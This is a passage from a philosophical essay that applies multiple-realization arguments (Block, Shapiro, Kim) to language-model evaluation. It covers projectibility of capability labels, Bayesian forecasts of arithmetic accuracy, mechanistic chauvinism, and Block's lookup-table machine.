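Block offers two such reasons. The first is that nature limits how a thing that does a certain job can be made. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films but real teacups have too little structure to do either. For example, anything that forms an image needs a material that lets light through without destroying the information the light carries, so even unrelated eyes will have some features in common.

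The second reason is that selection, learning and design favour whatever works. Pens are made of very different materials and work in very different ways, but they don't dissolve in ink, because nobody would make or buy one that did. Someone who has examined a hundred pens can safely predict that the next one won't dissolve either, even if it is of an unfamiliar make. Similarly, schoolchildren come to understand fractions through different lessons.

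Selection alone produces rather superficial similarities, since it favours anything that does the job. Deeper similarities arise if there are only a few ways to do the job. Block expects pens to share fewer deep similarities than computers or minds do, because a simple job can be done in more ways.

He therefore distinguishes properties that come from selection, learning or design working within nature's limits from those peculiar to a particular realizer. His best example of the first group is psychologist Roger Shepard's result about generalisation. When an animal has learned to respond to one stimulus, the probability that it responds the same way to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. If the probability halves over one unit, it falls to a quarter over two and an eighth over three. Shepard found curves of this shape in pigeons judging colours and in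 people judging Morse code. He also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's surroundings and needs, a good engineer would build the same curve into it. Block would expect the curve in any evolved perceiver, and even in a general-purpose artificial one.

His example of a peculiarity is the pain that some Second World War pilots felt in unpressurised aircraft, which turned out to be related to old dental work done without local anaesthetic. Stimulating the lining of the nose can revive such pains. Evolution is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, because it usually requires conditions that did not exist for early humans. We have little reason to expect it in a creature whose pain has a different physical basis.

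Block concludes that whether pain is projectible has no simple yes or no answer, because it is much more projectible for some properties than for others. Even green jadeite is weak evidence about nephrite, because both must look a certain way to count as jade, and there may be few ways for a stone to look like that.

Something similar should hold for trained networks, where selection happens through training. GPT-J's accuracy on ordinary sums belongs to Block's first group, to the extent that its training text rewarded right answers. Its tendency to give answers exactly 10 too low looks like a peculiarity, since nothing in training would reward it. A model with a different mechanism might well be as accurate without making this error.

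The reply depends on an accurate account of what selection favours, and Block warns that such accounts are easy to invent. For example, distracting pain makes creatures attend to an injury, which seems an obvious reason for evolution to favour it, but it would hinder someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle. It is just as easy to invent a reason why training should have produced general addition, so the evaluator needs evidence that training rewarded the particular property she wants to predict.

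### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro's *Multiple Realizations* (2000) raises a different difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma for anyone who claims that one kind has several realizers. If the supposed realizers share most of the properties that matter for the job, as steel and aluminium corkscrews do, they are not really different realizers. If they share few of those properties, few laws will be true of both, and those laws will be what Shapiro calls "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, or that both camera eyes and compound eyes let an animal see.

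*On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, a comment on Shapiro's paper, describes him as trying to protect biology, psychology and the social sciences from the consequences of his conclusion that multiple realization is not widespread. Shapiro's dilemma is still useful for checking claims about capabilities. For example, "All models that can add give right answers to sums" follows from the meaning of "can add", so it would be true no matter how much the mechanisms varied.

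Mark Couch notes that octopus and primate eyes use different pigments and focus light differently, but that they also respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. He concludes that their functions are similar but not the same. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale object that philosophers often describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes any two creatures seem to have the same mental state in different brain states. Someone could make the same mistake with models by describing the capability as "adds" and the mechanism as a list of weights.

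Carl Gillett replied to Shapiro that properties of a thing's parts can realize a property of the whole, so a property and its realizers need not belong to the same thing. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are both rigid, although their atoms differ. Wholes can therefore share the properties that matter for a law while their parts differ. Shapiro might answer that only the rigidity matters for pulling corks.

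The dilemma leaves out cases in which realizers share some important properties but not others. For example, among networks trained on modular addition, only the disc networks have a weak spot for opposite inputs, but both disc and torus networks need a number of frequencies that grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This shared law doesn't follow from the meaning of "adds", and nobody could have guessed it from the scores.

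Shapiro's argument succeeds against someone who defends a general label only on the grounds that its members do the same thing, but it does not prove that different mechanisms can never share a useful law.

### Ten models and two procedures

Projectibility therefore depends on the range of cases someone wants to predict, as well as on the property. Suppose ten models each score 98% on sums of two three-digit numbers. Eight use a general procedure and would get 95% of sums of two eight-digit numbers right. The other two use heuristics that work well for short numbers and would get only 10% of the longer sums right. An evaluator knows these figures but not which models use which method.

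There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. If the evaluator tests one model on 1,000 random pairs, its score will usually be within a percentage point of its accuracy on the full set. She can predict that accuracy without knowing anything about the model's mechanism, just as geologists with a random sample of jade didn't need to know about minerals. The prediction is also informative, since it covers more than 800,000 sums that the model has not been given.

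For eight-digit sums, her forecast for a model picked at random is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%.

The forecast of 78% accuracy is 17 points too low for eight of the ten models and 68 points too high for the other two. It would be right on average for a company that sent each sum to one of the ten at random, but it is a poor guide for anyone who has to choose a single model and rely on it.

Now suppose that she gives one model a single eight-digit sum, and it answers correctly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it uses the general procedure becomes

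(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 = 0.97.

| Result for one model | Chance of the general procedure | Forecast for its next eight-digit sum |
|---|---|---|
| No test beyond the original score | 0.80 | 78% |
| 100 more three-digit sums, all right | 0.80 | 78% |
| One eight-digit sum, right | 0.97 | 93% |
| Two eight-digit sums, both right | 0.997 | 95% |
| One eight-digit sum, wrong | 0.18 | 25% |

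The extra three-digit sums make no difference because both procedures get them right equally often. The strength of the evidence from a right answer depends on the ratio of the two success rates, which is 0.98/0.98 = 1 for three-digit sums and 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 for eight-digit ones. If the success rates for four-digit sums were 97% and 80%, the ratio would be about 1.2, and it would take about 12 right answers in a row to provide as much evidence as one right answer to an eight-digit sum.

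The calculation assumes that the evaluator picks the eight-digit sum at random. Heuristics might easily solve 10,000,000 + 20,000,000, so success on that sum would be very weak evidence of which procedure a model uses. The calculation also assumes that the two procedures are the only candidates, which is less likely to hold if someone adds an eleventh model from another developer.

### Evidence about one model and predictions about another

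Kim asks whether a finding about one realizer carries over to others. In the example, the question is whether one model's success should change the forecast for a second, untested model. The answer depends on why the evaluator was unsure.

| What the evaluator knows | Forecast for the second model | After the first model's success |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly eight of the ten use the general procedure | 78% | 76% |
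| All ten use the same procedure, with an 80% chance that it is the general one | 78% | 93% |

In the first case, the success even lowers the forecast slightly, because the first model is probably one of the eight general models, which leaves seven among the other nine. This resembles jade when the geologists know how common each mineral is but not which one they are holding. In the second case, the models are like emeralds, and anything learned about one of them applies to the rest. The original forecast is 78% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the category is projectible from one model to the next.

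An evaluator of real models will usually be somewhere between the two. She won't know the shares in advance, so a success will also be some evidence that the general procedure is common. How much it raises her forecast for another model depends on how strongly she expects the two models to be alike.

### When a label still predicts

A short formula shows what makes the label "can add" a good or bad basis for a forecast. Let p be the chance that a model uses the first of two mechanisms, and let s₁ and s₂ be the success rates of the two mechanisms on the new task. The variance that comes from not knowing the mechanism is

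p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂)².

For the ten models on eight-digit sums, the mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.85² = 0.116, so the typical error is the square root of that, or 34 percentage points. After a model gets one eight-digit sum right, the typical error falls to 13 points, and after two, to about 4.

The variance is zero if s₁ = s₂, however many mechanisms there are. Stating a range can make them equal by limiting the label to tasks on which the mechanisms do equally well. "Can add three-digit numbers" reliably describes all ten models, but "can add" does not if people take it to include longer numbers. The range may also have to specify how the question is worded. GPT-J did far better with small numbers and an instruction to output only a number than with larger numbers and no instruction.

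Shared training pressure can reduce either part of the formula. It may push every model towards one mechanism, so that p is close to 0 or 1. Weight decay seems to have done this in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, since every network that generalised had learned a variation of the same algorithm. Training pressure may also bring s₁ and s₂ closer together without changing the mechanisms. If developers trained all ten models on eight-digit sums until each got 95% right, the label would support forecasts for such sums even if two models still used heuristics.

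But shared training makes models alike only in some respects. The 100 BERT copies all failed on passive sentences, but their accuracy varied widely on sentences with subject and object swapped. Testing one copy would therefore show how the others handle passives, but not how accurate they are on swapped sentences.

Shared questions can also support prediction. When language models miss the same multiple-choice question, they tend to choose the same wrong option, so one model's wrong answer helps predict another's. This is true even if they choose it because the option is tempting and their internal mechanisms have little in common.

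If neither the range nor the training is enough, the evaluator needs a test that distinguishes the mechanisms. For the networks that follow a shuffle, longer sequences distinguished the associative algorithm from the parity-first one. The test only has to produce very different success rates for the two mechanisms, and that difference has to be linked to the cases she wants to predict. It doesn't have to reveal how either mechanism works.

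The test may use internal signs instead of answers, but the link between those signs and later behaviour is also a generalisation that holds only for a limited range of models. Among the small networks trained on brackets, for example, attention patterns predicted behaviour less reliably for combinations of depth and weight decay that the researchers had not used to fit the predictor.

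## Whether a non-human mechanism counts against a capability

Even when an evaluator can accurately predict a model's answers to addition problems, others may object that the model isn't really adding because it doesn't add as people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this mechanistic chauvinism. They define it as the tendency to treat any substantive difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does at least as well as the average person.

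Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition somewhat different from the one people use. The difference alone doesn't show that the model can't add, and the model might even add better than people. They propose asking whether the model's strategy is robust and general. A giant table of memorised sums fails this test because it can't handle new cases, unless the stated range is narrow enough for the table to cover completely.

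An unfamiliar method gives some reason for caution, because nobody knows in advance where a newly discovered circuit will fail. Teachers already know where children tend to go wrong with column addition. This uncertainty is a reason to test the model on more sums, after which it should be judged by the results rather than by the unfamiliarity of its method. A critic who insists on the human method also has to say which one, since children use several.

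Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers must start from human abilities when deciding what to look for in a model. They object to including physical implementation in the definition of an ability. If addition required neurons by definition, no silicon computer could add, and experiments would be irrelevant. This argument doesn't answer a critic who requires only that the model use the human algorithm, because a computer can also carry digits. They have to rely on the addition example to answer that critic.

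### When a failure has another cause

Mechanistic chauvinism leads people to dismiss a model's successes. Millière and Rathkopf describe a separate bias about its failures, auxiliary oversight, which is the assumption that a wrong answer always shows a lack of competence. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely the model's actual behaviour meets that standard.

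Sometimes a test requires a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) studied whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, because the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar.

A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat an internal step before it answers. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks into jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". In other cases a second mechanism interferes. For example, memorised answers spoiled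 a modular addition network's results although it had already formed the general procedure.

Explanations that blame a model's failure on a separate limitation can be used to excuse any failure. In one dispute, models had to complete letter patterns. If ABC becomes ABE, for example, MNO should become MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) scrambled the alphabet, found that performance dropped, and concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the failure comes from the parts that produce the model's normal successes or from other parts. An evaluator can test the counting explanation by giving the model help with counting, and if it still gets the analogies wrong, counting was not the main obstacle.

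### Chauvinism and liberalism

The word "chauvinism" has an older use in the philosophy of mind. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block applied it to theories that deny mental states to creatures that have them. He used "liberalism" for the opposite error of ascribing mental states to things that lack them. The theory that pain is a brain state is chauvinist if a creature without a brain can be in pain. Behaviourism, which defines a mental state by how a creature is disposed to respond to its surroundings, is liberal if something could respond in that way without having the state.

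Block argued that functionalism, Putnam's proposal that a mental state is defined by its place in a system of states, is also too liberal in attributing minds. He imagined a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show the incoming nerve signals. One man's only job is to press a button and change the card to M when the card reads G and a particular light comes on. Together the men reproduce a person's functional organisation, but it seems doubtful that the whole system has a mind. A functionalist could exclude this system by tying the theory more closely to human psychology, but the theory would then risk excluding creatures whose minds differ from ours. Block concluded that no version of functionalism avoids both errors.

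Definitions of a capability face a similar trade-off. A definition is too liberal if it counts stored answers to the test questions as the capability, and chauvinist if it requires the steps a human would take, since that excludes a till that adds in binary. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is meant to avoid both errors.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Some mechanisms do seem to disqualify a system. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it, but he denied that this view is chauvinist. He imagined Martians who behave just like people, trade with us and write for our journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from ours. People might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while Martians first translate the sentences into an artificial language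 that makes the logic explicit. Block thought it obvious that the Martians would still be intelligent.

Block's counterexample to behaviourism is an imagined machine, which Millière and Buckner (2026) compare with today's models in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Programmers list every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its answers are always sensible, but the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that the machine is not intelligent, and that the capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

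Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation had 1,000 words and each word had only ten sensible continuations, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block only needed the machine to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence.

A machine that answers from a list written last year can't say who won yesterday's match, and one reply is that this behaviour distinguishes it from something that thinks. But someone who has just spent a month at sea can't say who won either, and nobody doubts that she can think.

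The machine still has the capability to hold a sensible one-hour conversation, just as the complete table can add two-digit numbers. It lacks intelligence only if intelligence requires producing answers in a certain way. Some labels clearly do include such a requirement. "Long division", for example, names one way of dividing. "Mental rotation" also names a method, so someone who solves a spatial puzzle by comparing features has solved it without mental rotation.

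"Reasoning" may be a label of this kind. Millière and Buckner describe accounts on which a thinker draws an inference only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion. On these accounts, if language models have no beliefs, they can't reason, however good their answers are. Other accounts require only procedures that work the same way on any subject. A critic who adopts one of the stricter accounts isn't necessarily a chauvinist, but she is denying that the model goes through a certain process, not that it can solve the problems.

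Millière and Buckner also explain why language models are not literally Block's machine. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text absent from their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. In arithmetic, whether a model could store every answer depends on the range of numbers. A model with eight billion weights might conceivably store an answer for each of the 90,601 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300. But there are 8.1 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, or about a million for each weight. Reliable success on random eight-digit sums would therefore rule out a complete table without anyone looking inside the model.

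Millière and Buckner's survey describes a more careful sceptical view, that models succeed on cases similar to their training examples but become unreliable on less similar ones. On this view, the models fail the test of generality whether or not their methods are human, and researchers can check this with new cases.

### Clocks, planes and a cheating student

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply to Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They argue that equal performance doesn't show that the underlying processes are the same. Two clocks may look identical from outside although one is digital and the other analogue. Planes and birds both fly, but only planes burn jet fuel. Two students may pass the same exam although one cheated. This objection sounds chauvinist, but it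 concerns whether the processes are the same, not whether a non-human process counts against a capability.

A model's success with language is therefore not a theory of how people learn or use it. Kodner and colleagues point out that children encounter at most about ten million words or word pieces a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, which would take a child 30,000 years. The neural networks they reviewed also did not reproduce an asymmetry in children's errors. Children apply a regular pattern to irregular verbs in roughly 5% to 10% of cases, as in "feeled" for "felt", but very rarely make the reverse mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing".

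A non-human mechanism doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. Both clocks tell the time, and the plane flies. Only the cheating student lacks what the exam was meant to measure, because she would fail without her neighbour's notes. The honest student would still have it even with an unusual method.

Kodner and colleagues also doubt some of the reported successes. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, includes items that check whether a model matches verbs to their subjects. The subject is right next to the verb in two thirds of the items they inspected. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." A model could get every item right by matching the verb to the leftmost noun, a rule that fails on "Near the gates a guard is waiting". Kodner and colleagues accept that the existence of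 a shortcut doesn't prove that a model uses it or lacks grammatical knowledge.

Millière and Buckner cite later experiments in which models trained only on text with adjacent subjects and verbs still got agreement right when many words separated the two. That counts against a rule based only on the word before the verb, but not by itself against the leftmost-noun rule. In other later work, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made its agreement less accurate, so the model was using that information.

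McGrath and Russin are more optimistic about what psychologists can learn from networks. They consider deep networks the most plausible alternate realizers so far of human capacities such as recognising speech and objects, but add that proving this for any particular network will take more work. An alternate realizer must differ from the human mechanism in some way, so a difference alone can't disqualify it. If a language model turned out to use the kind of sentence structure that linguists describe, researchers could ask which operations it uses and whether any had to be built in. The answers could suggest a hypothesis about people, but testing it would require evidence from people as well as a successful model, so Kodner and colleagues' argument still applies.

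### Understanding through many mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to understanding, which they describe as seeing connections. They argue that models develop structures that serve a comparable function. A model can connect many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge to one internal feature, connect such features into facts, and sometimes replace memorised facts with a principle, as the modular addition networks did.

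Language models usually solve a problem through several different mechanisms at once. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" and makes both basketball and football more likely. Another responds to the name, favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The answer comes from the combined effect of the two pathways, neither of which resembles a single chain of reasoning.

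Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, shows that a network's internal organisation can be both orderly and disorderly. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they edited the activations to change the state of a square, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. Yet preliminary work suggests that it tracks the board through many local rules, including one that applies only if a piece has just been played on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state.

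Philosophers of science have often held that the deepest understanding relies on few principles, and some critics conclude that a sprawling set of rules can't amount to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can hold so little in mind at once. A model can use thousands of rules together, so understanding may require simplicity only in people. They also cite an argument that messy mechanisms limit generalisation. This is a more serious objection to a capability, because if it is right, the model should fail in ways that an evaluator can look for.

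### How far a bag of heuristics must reach

Many mechanisms could fall between Millière and Rathkopf's two examples, a general algorithm and a giant table. A much simplified bag of heuristics for addition helps show where that kind of mechanism might fall. It gets the last digit from a table of 100 one-digit sums and has a separate range rule for each block of ten possible answers, such as 90 to 99. The last digit and the block together determine the answer.

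| Length of both numbers | Complete table | Last digit and range rules | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 8,100 entries | 118 items | 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying |
| Three digits | 810,000 entries | 280 items | The same |
| Eight digits | 8.1 quadrillion entries | About 18 million items | The same |

For two-digit numbers, 118 items do the work of 8,100, so the bag can give right answers to many sums that never appeared in training. It is clearly more than memorisation. For eight-digit numbers it needs 18 million range rules, and training would have to supply evidence for nearly all of them. The last-digit table works for numbers of any length, so one part of the bag is fully general and the other is not. (The example leaves out how a rule detects that a sum belongs in its block, which is the harder part.)

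To count as a capability, a bag of heuristics must cover the range named in the capability's label, including cases that were not in the training data, and keep working when the wording changes. The breadth required therefore varies with the label. By this standard, Llama3-8B can add numbers up to 300 if its 97% accuracy is reliable enough for the purpose, regardless of how its neurons compute the answer.

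No finite test covers all whole numbers, but the mechanism can provide evidence about how far the capability reaches. If researchers found a separate range rule for each block of answers, they could expect errors beyond the last block. If they found a step that the model repeats for every column, they would have reason to expect right answers for longer numbers than anyone had tested. The evaluator can draw either conclusion without comparing the mechanism with anything in people.

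### Whether people would pass

Human competence has limits too. Suppose someone knows column addition but gets one column in a hundred wrong. She will get about 92% of eight-digit sums right, since 0.99⁸ is 0.92, but only 37% of hundred-digit sums. She can still add, so a general ability doesn't require reliable answers at every length.

Most people would say that she can, because they distinguish her method from her slips. Millière and Rathkopf make the same allowance by defining competence in terms of ideal conditions, and fairness requires extending it to models. A student who fails to solve a problem in her head may succeed with pencil and paper, and a model may succeed if it can write out intermediate steps. Repeating the test helps tell a slip from a missing rule. Slips tend to occur in different places each time, and checking removes many of them, whereas a system that lacks a rule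 keeps failing on the same kind of sum however much time it has. The distinction isn't perfect, since a child who has never learned to carry also makes the same mistake every time.

People's logical reasoning seems to depend on content as well as logical form. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that people more readily accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. People also find a standard logic puzzle easier when it concerns under-age drinkers than when it concerns letters and numbers, although a procedure that depended only on logical form would treat the two versions alike. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in language models.

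In one study that Beckmann and Queloz cite, a model had a circuit that followed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content often overrode that circuit. The model was less willing to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, the model could have a competence that another mechanism masks. A critic who takes the mistake as proof that the model can't reason would have to say the same of people who make it.

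Similar weaknesses don't show that models and people are equally competent. A critic can still point to variations of a task that people handle easily but a model does not. Once the critic has ruled out obstacles such as counting, these failures show that the model's capability is narrower than people's, and they would show this even if its mechanism were exactly like ours.
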